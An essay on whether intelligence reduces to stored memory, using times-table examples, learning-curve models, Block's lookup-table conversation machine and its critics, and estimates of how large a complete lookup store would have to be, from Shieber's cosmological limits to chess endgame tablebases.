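# Is intelligence mostly memory? Stored experience, generalisation and the judging of AI

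## What it means to say that competence is memory

Those who claim that intelligence is mostly memory hold that a person or machine with enough stored experience could handle almost anything by drawing on it. Critics reply that a capable mind shows its ability in cases it has never met, which no store contains. Poggio (2026) defends a recent version of the claim in *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution*. He argues that associative memory, which returns a stored item when something related to it comes up, is the origin and structural foundation of intelligence in both animals and artificial intelligence (AI). In disputes about AI, the same idea often appears as the complaint that a system has "only memorised" its answers. Much of the disagreement is about words, because "memory", "almost anything" and "enough" each have several meanings. The claim is plainly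 true on some of these meanings and indefensible on others.

### Competence, memory and generalisation

Competence here means reliable success over a range of tasks, whatever produces the success. Linguists and psychologists, following Noam Chomsky, instead distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is what someone does on a given occasion. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the examples of a student who cheats, and so performs well without competence, and one who knows the material but panics, and so performs badly despite being competent. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and conclude that a model relying on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent at addition, since it could not apply the table to new sums. Their definition makes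 the strictest form of the memory claim false whatever the evidence shows, while the definition used here leaves that question to the evidence. It does keep one lesson from the older distinction, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies to AI: the result of a single test cannot establish a capacity or rule it out.

Memory has a broad sense and a narrow one. In their encyclopedia entry *Memory*, Andonovski and Michaelian (2025) describe it as the capacity that lets past experience modify and shape an agent's behaviour. That covers recalling one's tenth birthday party, knowing what a word means and being able to ride a bicycle. *Definition of Memory for the Cognitive Sciences* defines it as any process that preserves information through time and keeps it usable for computation, which also covers computers. So in the broad sense, memory is any lasting trace of learning. In the narrow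 sense, it is a record of particular cases, such as a question and its answer. People can keep such a record after forgetting how they acquired it, as most adults know their times tables but could not describe the lesson. Philosophers still dispute how broadly to use the word. Michaelian (2015), replying to a far more restrictive account by Klein, settles on something in between.

Generalisation is success on cases that differ from those a system was trained on or has met. In *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024) note that researchers also use the word for the process of forming a rule from examples, and for the rule itself. They repeat the field's old maxim that generalisation begins where memorisation ends. Generalisation also comes in degrees. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) holds that a program that plays noughts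 and crosses by checking every possible board does not generalise at all, because nothing can be new to it. He describes a classifier that sorts new photographs of cats and dogs as generalising locally, and a robot that could make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen as generalising broadly.

Most of the AI systems now in dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and often trained further to solve problems and follow instructions. The text it learns from is its training data. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, which fill about 32 gigabytes. Its training data was 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which fill about 7 terabytes. The text takes up about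 two hundred times as much space as the parameters, so the model does not keep all of it word for word.

### Four ways to get 7 × 8

The claim that competence is memory has at least four readings. Being able to multiply 7 by 8 is a small example of competence, and each reading gives a different account of where the answer, 56, comes from.

On the exact-lookup reading, competence could mean finding the identical case in a store and giving its recorded answer. A store that pairs every possible input with a ready-made output is a lookup table. A times table for the digits 0 to 9 has 100 cells, and the cell for 7 and 8 holds 56. A chip can store and read this table with about 3,000 transistors, by the estimate in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*. It decodes the address and reads the cell without multiplying. The table gives the right answer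 for every pair of single digits, but it cannot answer 37 × 46 because it has no cell for it. Ned Block's imaginary conversation machine of 1981, described in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), is a vastly larger lookup table.

Now suppose somebody has rubbed out the 56. On the similar-case reading, competence means finding stored cases that resemble the new one and answering as they were answered. The four cells around the gap hold 49, 63, 48 and 64. Copying any of them gives a wrong answer, though a close one. Averaging two that face each other across the gap gives exactly 56, because the table climbs in equal steps along each row and each column. Averaging fails at the edge of the table. If 9 × 9 is missing, its only neighbours are on the near side and both hold 72. And nothing in the table is close to 37 × 46. Success therefore depends largely on what counts as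 similar and on what one does with the similar cases.

Human recall of the times tables is somewhat like this. Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues (2016), in *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, collected more than 90,000 answers from 513 players of a mental-arithmetic game. In multiplication, 43% of the errors were the correct answer to a neighbouring problem in the table. Unlike a faulty chip, people who get 6 × 8 wrong are more likely to say 42 or 54, the answers to 6 × 7 and 6 × 9, than 47 or 49.

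On the recombination reading, competence consists of retrieving stored pieces, including procedures, and putting them together. A cheap calculator multiplies 7 by 8 this way. Its circuit writes 8 in binary as 1000, so it shifts the 7 three places, and each shift doubles the number, giving 14, 28 and then 56. The circuit needs about 1,500 transistors, half as many as the table, and the same steps work for larger numbers if the registers are wide enough. Similarly, a pupil doing long multiplication works out 37 × 46 from four entries in the times table and a rule for placing and adding them: 42 + 180 + 280 + 1,200 = 1,702. The pupil recalls the pieces but works out their combination, and need never have stored 1,702. People who disagree about whether to call the whole performance "memory" may agree on every fact about it.

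A person's skill at multiplication can fit more than one of these readings. Children first calculate products, then shift to retrieving them from memory around the fourth grade, according to *Contribution of working memory in multiplication fact network in children may shift*. Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025) write in *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network in the solution of complex multiplication* that adults retrieve most single-digit products but mix retrieval with calculation for problems such as 3 × 17.

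On the remaining reading, the all-learning one, competence is memory because people must keep whatever they learn somewhere. Skycak argues for this in *It's Memory All The Way Down* by asking, of every proposed exception, where the improvement is kept. If a graduate student gets better at having research ideas, the improvement must be stored in memory between one idea and the next, or there would be no improvement. This seems right, but the broad sense of "memory" nearly guarantees it. The table, the guess from neighbours and the doubling circuit all count as memory on this reading, so it doesn't help predict which of them will get 37 × 46 right. Skycak also counts instinct as memory, part of the brain's "base installation", which makes it hard to think of anything a mind does well that wouldn't count.

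He claims less than his title suggests. He holds that all learning is storage, but denies that every thought is a retrieval. He has in mind students who skip recall practice because they think real learning is something higher. The claim has content as advice to them, but very little as a theory of how competence works. It has even less if Michaelian is right, in *Is memory a natural kind?*, that the various kinds of memory do not form a single natural kind, since "it's memory" would then not even identify a mechanism.

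Morris and colleagues make the broad sense of memory informative by dividing all the information a trained model holds about its training data into two parts. One part is specific to that dataset, and they call it unintended memorisation. The other part concerns the process that produces such data, and they call it "generalization" or "intended memorization" interchangeably. Their example is a training text that states the value of 2 to the power 100. A model that reproduces the number may have memorised the text or may be able to do the calculation, and you can't tell which from the output alone.

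### Almost all of what?

"Memory could handle almost all tasks" may refer to occasions, meaning each separate time someone has something to do, or to kinds of task. The share that memory handles can differ between the two counts when some kinds are much more common than others. Word frequencies in text are the standard example of this unevenness. They roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency falls as a power of its rank.

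Suppose there are a million kinds of task, and each occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/rank, so that the tenth commonest turns up a tenth as often as the commonest. The share of occasions that belongs to the commonest *m* kinds is then

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000).

A sum of this form is close to the natural logarithm of its last denominator plus 0.577. For the most common 1% of kinds, or 10,000, the top of the fraction is about 9.79 and the bottom about 14.39, so the share is 68%. A store that covers only those kinds is therefore enough for about two-thirds of all occasions, even though it leaves out 99% of the kinds.

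The 750 or so most common kinds of task make up half of the occasions. After that, each tenfold growth of the store adds only about 16 percentage points, so 100,000 kinds cover 84% of occasions and the other 900,000 cover the rest. The share also depends on the total number of kinds. If there were a billion, on the same pattern, the same 10,000 would cover 46%. If every kind were equally common, 1% of the kinds would make up 1% of the occasions and there would be no ambiguity. Nobody has counted the kinds of task in a human life, and the figure of a million only illustrates how much the share of kinds can differ from the share of occasions.

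Researchers who model learning often count occasions. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, defines the level of learning as the probability that the next situation is one the learner has already mastered and not forgotten. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, studies the simplest such learner, which stores every case it meets, recalls the answer if the case recurs and otherwise has no answer. If case *i* has probability *θᵢ*, the expected error after *n* cases is the sum over all *i* of *θᵢ*(1 − *θᵢ*)ⁿ, which is the probability that the next case was not among the first *n*. By this formula, a learner facing the million kinds meets an unfamiliar one on about 31% of occasions after 100,000 tasks, 15% after a million and just under 3% after ten million. At one task a minute for sixteen hours a day, a million tasks take not quite three years and ten million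 take more than twenty-eight.

Error can fall much more slowly when the number of kinds is unlimited. Hutter shows that if a kind's frequency falls as its rank to the power −(*α* + 1), error falls as *n* to the power −*α*/(*α* + 1). For *α* = 0.1, halving the error takes about two thousand times as much experience.

Neither model includes generalisation, as Novikov says explicitly of his own. Nor does a slow learning curve show that a learner only stores examples. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) finds the same exponent for networks that learn to classify structured data, where any single example is so improbable that stored examples cannot explain the curve. According to the theory in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), when data has a long tail of rare cases, a system may have to memorise individual oddities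 to come close to the best possible accuracy on new cases, which counts against the maxim that generalisation begins where memorisation ends.

### How much is enough

"With enough stored experience" can mean a store of any logically possible size. A complete table for any finite task exists mathematically, whether or not anything could hold it. On this interpretation the exact-lookup reading can't be refuted, but nothing follows from it about any actual mind.

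Memory can also mean a store that someone could build. *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* shows how far this is from a theoretical store, using Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model that fills about 40 gigabytes. A table with an output for every possible input to that model would take about 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes, and data centres on every planet in the galaxy could hold only a tiny fraction of it. The essay criticises an argument about consciousness by Erik Hoel, who replied that a machine can be used in a theoretical argument even if it is too big to build. Both positions are reasonable, since Hoel is discussing a theoretical store and the essay a buildable one.

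Memory can also mean what one life or one training run supplies, and this sense applies to the people and models we have. In *Memory*, Thompson (2005) roughly estimates one person's long-term store at "perhaps billions of bytes". The 2024 model was trained on 7 trillion bytes of text and has 32 billion bytes of parameters. A claim that holds for a model trained on that much text may well fail for a child.

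### What a judge of AI has to settle first

A judge who sees a system answer 7 × 8 correctly learns almost nothing about how it will do on the next question. If the system looks answers up, it will fail on any question outside its table. If it works from similar cases, its accuracy should fall as questions become less like those it has seen. If it recombines what it has stored, it should handle unusual combinations of familiar parts but fail when it lacks a part. If "memory" means everything the system has learned, then calling its competence memory gives the judge no way to predict how it will do.

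These readings are easy to confuse. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) centrally argues that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Despite the theory's name, this is the similar-case reading. It makes the testable prediction that a task's rarity, relative to its difficulty, should matter more for models than for people. For example, slightly changing the rules of chess should make a model play far worse but a person only a little worse. But the essay also allows that models can do a rare task if it splits into common ones, such as both multiplying 132 by 832 and naming the capital of Bolivia. That is recombination, and it makes the theory much harder to refute. A surprising success can always be explained as similar enough to the training data, or as a combination of familiar parts, unless the judge has defined beforehand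 what counts as similar and what the parts are.

The judge must also specify the amount of experience. Chollet observes that with unlimited training data, developers can give a system any level of skill at a given task, so he would measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. The judge then has to decide what the test samples. The system that has stored 10,000 kinds of task scores 68% on a test drawn from everyday occasions, but 1% on a test that draws every kind of task with equal probability.

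## A machine that answers everything from a stored list

A times table answers only a narrow set of questions. Philosophers use an imaginary machine to ask whether exact lookup could support something as broad as conversation. Ned Block described the machine, since nicknamed "Blockhead", in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It can carry on any typed conversation for an hour by finding the conversation so far in a stored list and typing the line that comes next. Block thinks it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, and he uses it to argue against the view that intelligence depends only on what a system can do, and not on what goes on inside it.

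### The view Block attacks

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person for a fixed time, say an hour. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Some people thought that intelligence consists in passing this test, where "intelligence" means being able to think or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else.

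Block repairs this view before attacking it. Judges are too easy to fool. ELIZA, a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, so impressed its programmer's secretary that she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore drops the judge and grants, for the sake of argument, that someone can define a sensible reply. He also requires only the capacity to reply sensibly, since a paralysed person, or one who chose to act stupid, would still be intelligent. He calls the revised view the neo-Turing Test conception, which holds that conversational intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

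This is a form of behaviourism, the view that mental states are nothing more than behaviour and tendencies to behave. The usual objections to behaviourism do little to weaken this version. A person who feels no pain can act as if in pain, but it is hard to see how something with no intelligence could imitate it perfectly. Block designed his machine to be an unintelligent thing that does so.

### How the machine works

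A person can type only so many characters in an hour, and a keyboard has a limited number of keys, so the number of different exchanges that fit into an hour is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers who list them all and keep only those in which one party's lines make sense throughout. They can be lenient about what makes sense, so nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the judge opens with "Let's see you talk nonsense".

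The machine stores the conversations its makers keep. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds every stored conversation that begins with A, picks one at random and types its second line, B. The judge then types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth line, and so on until the hour is up. The machine always has a reply because the list contains a sensible continuation for anything the judge could type in the time left.

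In an example from McDermott's *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the judge remarks that it is sunny, the machine answers that the forecast was for rain, and the judge admits to lying. The machine looks up those three lines and finds its next one, "I guess I pass the first part of the test!"

Block also describes a version that searches a tree. The programmers write a single reply to each possible opening, then a single reply to each thing the judge might say next, and so on. If the judge could type only "yes" or "no" and had three turns, they would need 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 replies. Having one person in mind helps them write the replies. In 1981 Block used his Aunt Bertha as the example. In his later *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, she is Aunt Bubbles, who responds to "Explain general relativity" with "Ask my nephew, he's the professor."

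The tree has no separate place to store facts from the conversation. Suppose the judge gives the name Pradeep and later asks the machine to repeat it. An ordinary program would store the name and retrieve it when asked. The tree instead has a separate branch for each name the judge might give, such as Pradeep, Fred or Michio, and each branch contains its own answer. McDermott adds that the programmers would have to store a delay with each reply, since Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

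### The argument and its reach

Block's case against the neo-Turing Test conception has three premises:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The list-searching machine is logically possible and has that capacity.
3. The machine is not intelligent.

So intelligence is not that capacity. Nobody could build the machine, but Block replies that a definition fails if a counterexample is logically possible.

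Block also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the character of the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism. Two systems could behave identically, and would do so in any other circumstances, yet differ in intelligence because of what happens inside them. Block admits that the machine as first described does not quite show this, because a set of sensible replies need not match those of any real person. To close the gap, he would have the programmers use a theory of Aunt Bertha's psychology to work out exactly what she would say.

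Psychologism does not require intelligent beings to think the way people do. Block imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but process information quite differently, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing sensible replies is unintelligent. He cannot say in any detail what the machine lacks, beyond a "richness" that perhaps involves general principles of learning and problem solving. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it would include paper clips, which a person can do without knowing what life is.

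The argument is also compatible with treating Turing's test as evidence of intelligence. In a mailing-list post, *Re: PHIL/AI: Humongous Lookup Table*, Porter (1997) compares the test to a thermometer. Rising mercury is good evidence that a liquid is hot, even though being hot is not the same as making mercury rise, and other things can make it rise too.

### Borrowed intelligence

Most readers accept at once that the machine is not intelligent. Block explains that this is because all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. He argues that this is not true of every program, since a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, even though people gave it the methods, just as children's intelligence is their own and not their parents'. But when the list-searching machine makes a pun, a programmer has already thought of that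 pun for that point in the conversation.

Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent" by adding a condition about what goes on inside. He replies with the case of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves in his game against the other. Anyone who learns this stops regarding Jones as a genius, even though the moves are the same. So our ordinary idea of intelligence already allows that a performance can mislead us about the performer.

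The example differs from the machine because Jones needs both grandmasters to be present and thinking. Block distinguishes his machine from a two-way radio for the same reason. A radio gives sensible replies only because a person at the other end hears the questions, whereas the machine's programmers finished their work before the judge typed a word. A closer parallel is Block's mnemonist, a person with a photographic memory who memorises conversations written by a team of brilliant philosophers and can then hold a brilliant philosophical conversation alone. The philosophers get the credit for the ideas, but the mnemonist is still a person who thinks, as Block grants in a note. The case therefore shows only that someone can talk philosophy well without understanding it, not that something can talk sensibly without thinking at all.

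Block says in another note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing is of the most elementary kind. The examples of the chess player and the mnemonist make this conclusion easier to accept, but it is based on how simple lookup is.

### Does the machine's behaviour give it away?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner process. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he says that as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside. If he is right, Block has not found two systems that behave alike but differ in intelligence.

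In an online exchange, McDermott objected that nobody can write an answer in advance to "What time is it?" or to a remark about a sonic boom. Moravec (1991), a roboticist, responded in *Re: Turing Test* by suggesting that the machine begin by explaining that it is in a sealed bunker with only a teletype. Block handles questions about the news in much the same way, by having the programmers imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years. A judge might also describe an invention that is new to the machine, such as a laser. A commenter posting as NedBlock (2010) pointed out that this description is one of the things a judge could type, so the programmers have already written a reply to it. Like Chollet's program for noughts and crosses, the machine never receives an input that it was not prepared for.

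The time limit is a harder problem for Block, because the machine cannot continue once its stored conversations end. He first answers that people have limits too. Few could pass a test lasting ninety years, and none could pass one lasting five hundred. The critic can reply that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never got bored or died, while the machine would still stop. Block accepts this, and in his later account he calls it a very important difference. But he thinks the reply supports his case against behaviourism, because saying what people could do with unlimited memory requires separating the part of the mind that thinks from the parts that remember and get bored, and a behaviourist is not entitled to make that distinction.

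This seems a good answer to Ben-Yami as well. A larger table can remove any particular difference in behaviour, and Block argues that the method would even extend to a robot, since an intelligent being could have senses that register only finitely many patterns. Every such table runs out somewhere, and a behaviourist may insist that what happens after that point is behaviour too. But people also stop somewhere, and to explain why stopping counts against the table and not the person, we have to say what stopped each of them. The calculator circuit and the times table differ in the same way, since the circuit needs only wider registers to go further, while the table needs somebody to fill in new cells.

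### Could the table be a mind in another form?

McDermott questions whether the machine is unintelligent. He thinks we should compare a person with the whole system, including the table, and that people who call the machine unintelligent are judging only its search routine. They picture a clerk looking up answers in a book, and they rightly judge that someone who can find square roots only in a printed table does not fully understand square roots.

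McDermott then asks how the table could come to exist, and rules out Block's team of writers. If an actor sat at the other end of the line and improvised Aunt Bertha's replies, everyone would call that cheating. Now suppose a crowd of actors records a reply to each thing the judge might say next, always staying one turn ahead. The judge is still talking to actors, with a short delay. The actors could stay two turns ahead, then three, then the full hour. McDermott sees no point at which the delay becomes long enough that the judge is no longer talking to them.

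His alternative begins with a computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. The model holds a store of beliefs. It reads a remark, works out a reply, updates its beliefs and waits for the next remark. McDermott assumes that such a model could exist and that it would have whatever mental states she has, leaving conscious experience aside. He then rewrites the program by the kind of steps that compilers use to make software faster:

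- Replace the instruction "read the next remark" with a separate branch for every remark the judge could make.
- Within each branch, both the remark and the model's beliefs are now fixed, so carry out in advance every calculation that depends on them and keep only the reply.
- Do the same for the next remark in every branch, and continue until the hour is used up.

By the end, the program no longer has a store of beliefs. The model's belief that Aunt Bertha's husband is called Herb remains only as the word "Herb" in every branch where the judge asks for his name. The program is now a gigantic series of if-then lines that works just like Block's list, but its replies did not change at any step. McDermott asks at which step the program stopped being intelligent, finds no plausible candidate, and concludes that nobody can simply assume the table has no mind.

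The lack of a sharp boundary does not prove much, since removing grains one at a time will turn a heap of sand into something that is not a heap. To work out in advance what the model would reply to a remark, the compiler has to run the model on that remark, or do something equivalent. If running the model amounts to thinking, the thinking happens during compilation and the finished table contains the results. McDermott calls the rewriting "perfectly mindless", but his objection to the actors seems to apply to it too.

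Block's 1981 paper also suggests a reply. He says in a note that some systems that manipulate symbols would be intelligent, and that others are not because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among our mental states. In the model, one belief about Herb can combine with other beliefs and influence thousands of different replies, which no single item in the table does. Someone who accepts Block's view can therefore call the model intelligent and the table unintelligent without saying exactly where the boundary lies. McDermott would answer that, over one hour, a belief can be nothing more than an enormous list of ways the system would respond. That is behaviourism again, so he and Block end up disagreeing about what the machine was supposed to settle. McDermott does show that the machine's lack of intelligence needs an argument, and Block's talk of "richness" is too thin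 to supply one.

### Who is on the other end?

Another reply grants that there is a mind behind the conversation but places it outside the machine. In a mailing-list post, *PHIL/AI: Humongous Lookup Table*, Finney (1997) noted that his telephone conversed in perfect English. Nobody thinks a telephone threatens Turing's test, because the caller is talking to the person at the other end. Finney suggested that a table made by recording a conscious program's answers is also a telephone, except that it is "a channel into the past", since the program had its reactions before anyone asked the questions.

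This account fits a table made from a model or written by a team. Block stresses that, unlike in a telephone call, nobody at the other end hears the question. The account also doesn't cover a table that arose by accident, since no person or model produced its answers.

Moravec attributes the mind to the table itself. In 1991 he wrote that he would consider a tree covering a whole human lifetime of responses as intelligent as a human, because it encodes all of one person's possible thoughts and reactions, in a very uncompact way. Moravec (1999), in *RE: Implementation*, went further and wrote that the table's contents make it a conscious being if they encode coherent conversation that exhibits memory, learning and feelings. As hal (1999), a contributor to the same discussion, understood the reasoning in *Re: Implementation*, the program determines the table and the table holds enough information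 to reconstruct the program, so the two are the same thing in different forms.

hal doubted the second step, because a table records answers and leaves out the feelings and rejected alternatives behind them. Some people keep a secret all their lives, and a sufficiently secretive program might never reveal its private thoughts in any conversation. Multiplication gives a simpler case. One circuit gets 56 by doubling 7 three times, and another could get it by adding 7 eight times. Both produce the same 100-cell table, and nobody could tell from the cells which circuit had filled them. So a table can fix everything a system would say and still leave open how the system arrived at it.

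The fact that a table of a system's responses could exist in theory does not show that the system uses one. Moravec (1998), in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, observes that any interactive mechanism, even a human being, can be viewed as a compact encoding of a script with responses to every possible history of inputs. This is true of people whether or not they look anything up. Similarly, a calculator gives the same single-digit products as a times table without storing one.

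### Where the right answers come from

Block's machine is competent at hour-long conversation by the definition used here, whether or not it thinks. The exact-lookup reading is therefore coherent, because reliable success can come from a process quite unlike the one that normally produces it. But lookup does not explain why the entries are right. If someone filled the 100 cells of a times table with random whole numbers from 0 to 81, the chance of getting them all correct would be about 1 in 10¹⁹¹. The entries could logically be right by luck, as Block's cosmic accident shows, but in practice somebody has to multiply, count, or copy from a person or machine that did. Block's programmers use imagination and judgement to write the machine's lines. If they had copied those lines from another list, someone would have had to write that list.

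Experience can fill some cells without this work. A person who has counted the chairs in seven rows of eight can write down 56 without multiplying. But experience supplies only the cases that have come up, and almost none of the conversations on Block's list will ever take place, so the programmers had to work out what a sensible person would say in each one. Most of their list is therefore not a record of experience, and a learner that relies only on its own past will meet questions for which it has no entry.

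## How large a complete store would be, and whether its size matters

Even if Block's programmers could write every line, nobody could store the list, an objection Block raises himself. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of these also make sense and that an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

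The tree-searching version is smaller, because only the judge's remarks create new branches. If the judge types fifty of the hundred sentences, the tree ends in 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Block also suggests restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. If that cut the number of meaningful sentences to a million, the tree would still need 10³⁰⁰ branches. Each further remark by the judge multiplies the size of the tree by the number of things the judge could say. Block admits that technical tricks only postpone this explosion, but thinks they might postpone it long enough. The machine might only have to do as well as ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble.

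### A sum and a small language model

Nobody can say exactly how many sentences make sense, so in *Is It Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), Levesque chose a task that allows an exact count. He was responding to a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, who imagines himself in a room with a large book. People pass in messages in Chinese, which Searle cannot read, and he follows the book's instructions for writing characters in reply. The people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he understands none of the messages. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's target is "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Searle argues that following rules for symbols is not enough to give them meaning.

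Levesque replaces the Chinese room with a summation room. Each message is a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person inside, who cannot add, looks up the sum in a book and copies it out. The book has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for all twenty numbers, with the sums at the last level. The book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries, although each question fits on a single page. A book with 10²⁰ entries, which Levesque thought was about the limit of what anyone could build, would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

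In *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, Julian D'Costa uses a similar calculation to get a figure of 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes for a table to replace the language model Pythia-12b. The model reads up to 2,048 tokens at a time from a vocabulary of 50,688, which allows 50,688²⁰⁴⁸, or about 4.4 × 10⁹⁶³⁵, different inputs of full length. For each input, the model gives a score to every token that could come next. At eight bytes a score, each entry in the table takes up about 400 kilobytes. Storing only the best next token would lower the exponent by about five.

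### The longest conversation a store could cover

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, asks how long a conversation the largest possible store could cover. He assumes that people speak 200 words a minute and that English, because it is so predictable, carries only about five bits of information per word. Speech then carries information at a rate *β* of 1,000 bits a minute, or 16.7 bits a second. A conversation of *t* seconds carries *βt* bits, so there are about 2^(*βt*) different conversations of that length. At five bits a word, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sentences of twenty words, which agrees with Miller's estimate.

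A spherical store of radius *r* holds *αr*³ bits, where *α* is the number of bits per unit of volume multiplied by 4π/3, from the formula for the volume of a sphere. Suppose the store needs at least one bit for each conversation. The longest conversations it can cover are those for which 2^(*βt*) = *αr*³. Taking logarithms to base 2 gives

*t* = log₂(*αr*³) ÷ *β*.

Shieber generously allows one bit for every cube with sides of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, the Planck length. In an earlier paper, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he explains that resolving anything smaller would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. He takes the radius of the universe to be 6.9 billion light years, half the distance light travels in the universe's age. A store of that size holds about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The logarithm of that number is about 610, and dividing by *β* gives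 36.6 seconds, or about 120 words.

A signal would take billions of years to cross such a store, so Shieber also requires that the question reach the edge and the answer return before the conversation ends. The radius in light-seconds can then be at most half the length of the conversation in seconds, which gives a radius of 13.5 light-seconds and a conversation of 26.9 seconds. This version of the limit no longer depends on the age of the universe.

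| Store | Longest conversation |
|---|---|
| The universe, one bit per Planck volume | 36.6 seconds |
| Same density, with time for a signal to go out and back | 26.9 seconds |
| Same density, the size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| Same density, radius of one mile | 23.1 seconds |
| Radius of one mile, one terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

Extra space makes little difference, because the length of conversation a store can cover grows only with the logarithm of its size. A universe ten times as wide would hold a thousand times as many bits, which would add 0.6 seconds. Leaving conversations out also helps little. A store that covered only half of them would gain 0.06 seconds, and one that covered one in a billion would gain less than two seconds.

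Block's tree would allow a conversation about twice as long, because only the judge's words create branches and so the limit applies only to the time the judge spends speaking. That is still around a minute, and Shieber argues that a conversation this short is not a Turing test. An hour of speech at his rate has about 10¹⁸⁰⁶² possible versions, far more than Block's 10¹⁵⁰⁰. In 2007 he calculated that even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the limit would be about 800 words, or four minutes of speech.

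### A complete table that exists

Complete tables are possible when a task is narrow enough. Chess endgame tablebases now give the result with best play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. There are about 424 trillion legal positions with seven pieces, and the widely used Syzygy tables store their results in about 18 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A program that reaches one of these positions can look up whether it is won, drawn or lost and choose its move accordingly. In one seven-piece position the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate, and no human player could be expected to find them.

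The programmers got these results by having computers work backwards from checkmate, one move at a time, rather than by collecting them from games. The finished files take up only about a third of a bit per position, because long runs of similar positions have the same result and a short code can stand for the whole run. Even this complete table relies on a little calculation, because the files save memory by omitting some results that a program can recover by looking a move ahead.

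Each extra piece has made chess endgame tables more than a hundred times as large. At that rate, tables for all the endings with eight pieces would take about two petabytes, and programmers have produced some of them. But a game starts with 32 pieces, and chess has more than 10⁴⁴ legal positions. At a third of a bit per position, a table of them all would take about 10⁴³ bytes. Strong chess programs therefore calculate their moves for most of the game and consult the tables near the end.

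### What good answers from a small device show

*Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that a lookup table can reduce computing to a minimum, given enough memory. Several writers argue that if a device has too little memory for the table and still gives the right answers, it must be computing them or have compressed them.

Levesque uses this reasoning against Searle. Defenders of AI had replied to Searle that the man in the room may not understand Chinese, but the whole system of man and book does. Searle answered that if the man memorised the book, there would be no system apart from him, and he still would not understand. Levesque objects that this depends on the book. A man who memorised a good course in Chinese would end up knowing Chinese, so Searle needs a book that produces the right replies without teaching the language. The giant book of sums would do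 this for addition, but it cannot exist. A book that can exist has to split the numbers up and combine stored sums of smaller ones, and Levesque holds that anyone who memorised such a book would have learned to add. He asks why open-ended Chinese should be easier to fake than the addition of twenty numbers, if nobody can fake even that.

This works better against Block's table than against Searle's book. Searle never said that his book was a table, and he would agree that it contains procedures. He denies that following procedures amounts to understanding. Levesque grants that someone who has memorised the short book of sums may not realise that the marks are numbers. They may still know how to add, because adding is largely following a procedure. But if someone had no idea that the Chinese word for "dog" refers to dogs, we would hesitate to say that they understand it.

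Shieber applies the reasoning to conversation. A judge hears only a few conversations, which a small store could easily hold, so Shieber first has to infer the machine's general capacity from that sample. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a partly red board, where 75 hits on red out of 100 would mean that red probably covers at least half of the board. By his calculation, if a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen ones is below e^(−*k*/16). That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. No store is big enough to hold half of all minute-long conversations, so a machine that can handle that many cannot have memorised them.

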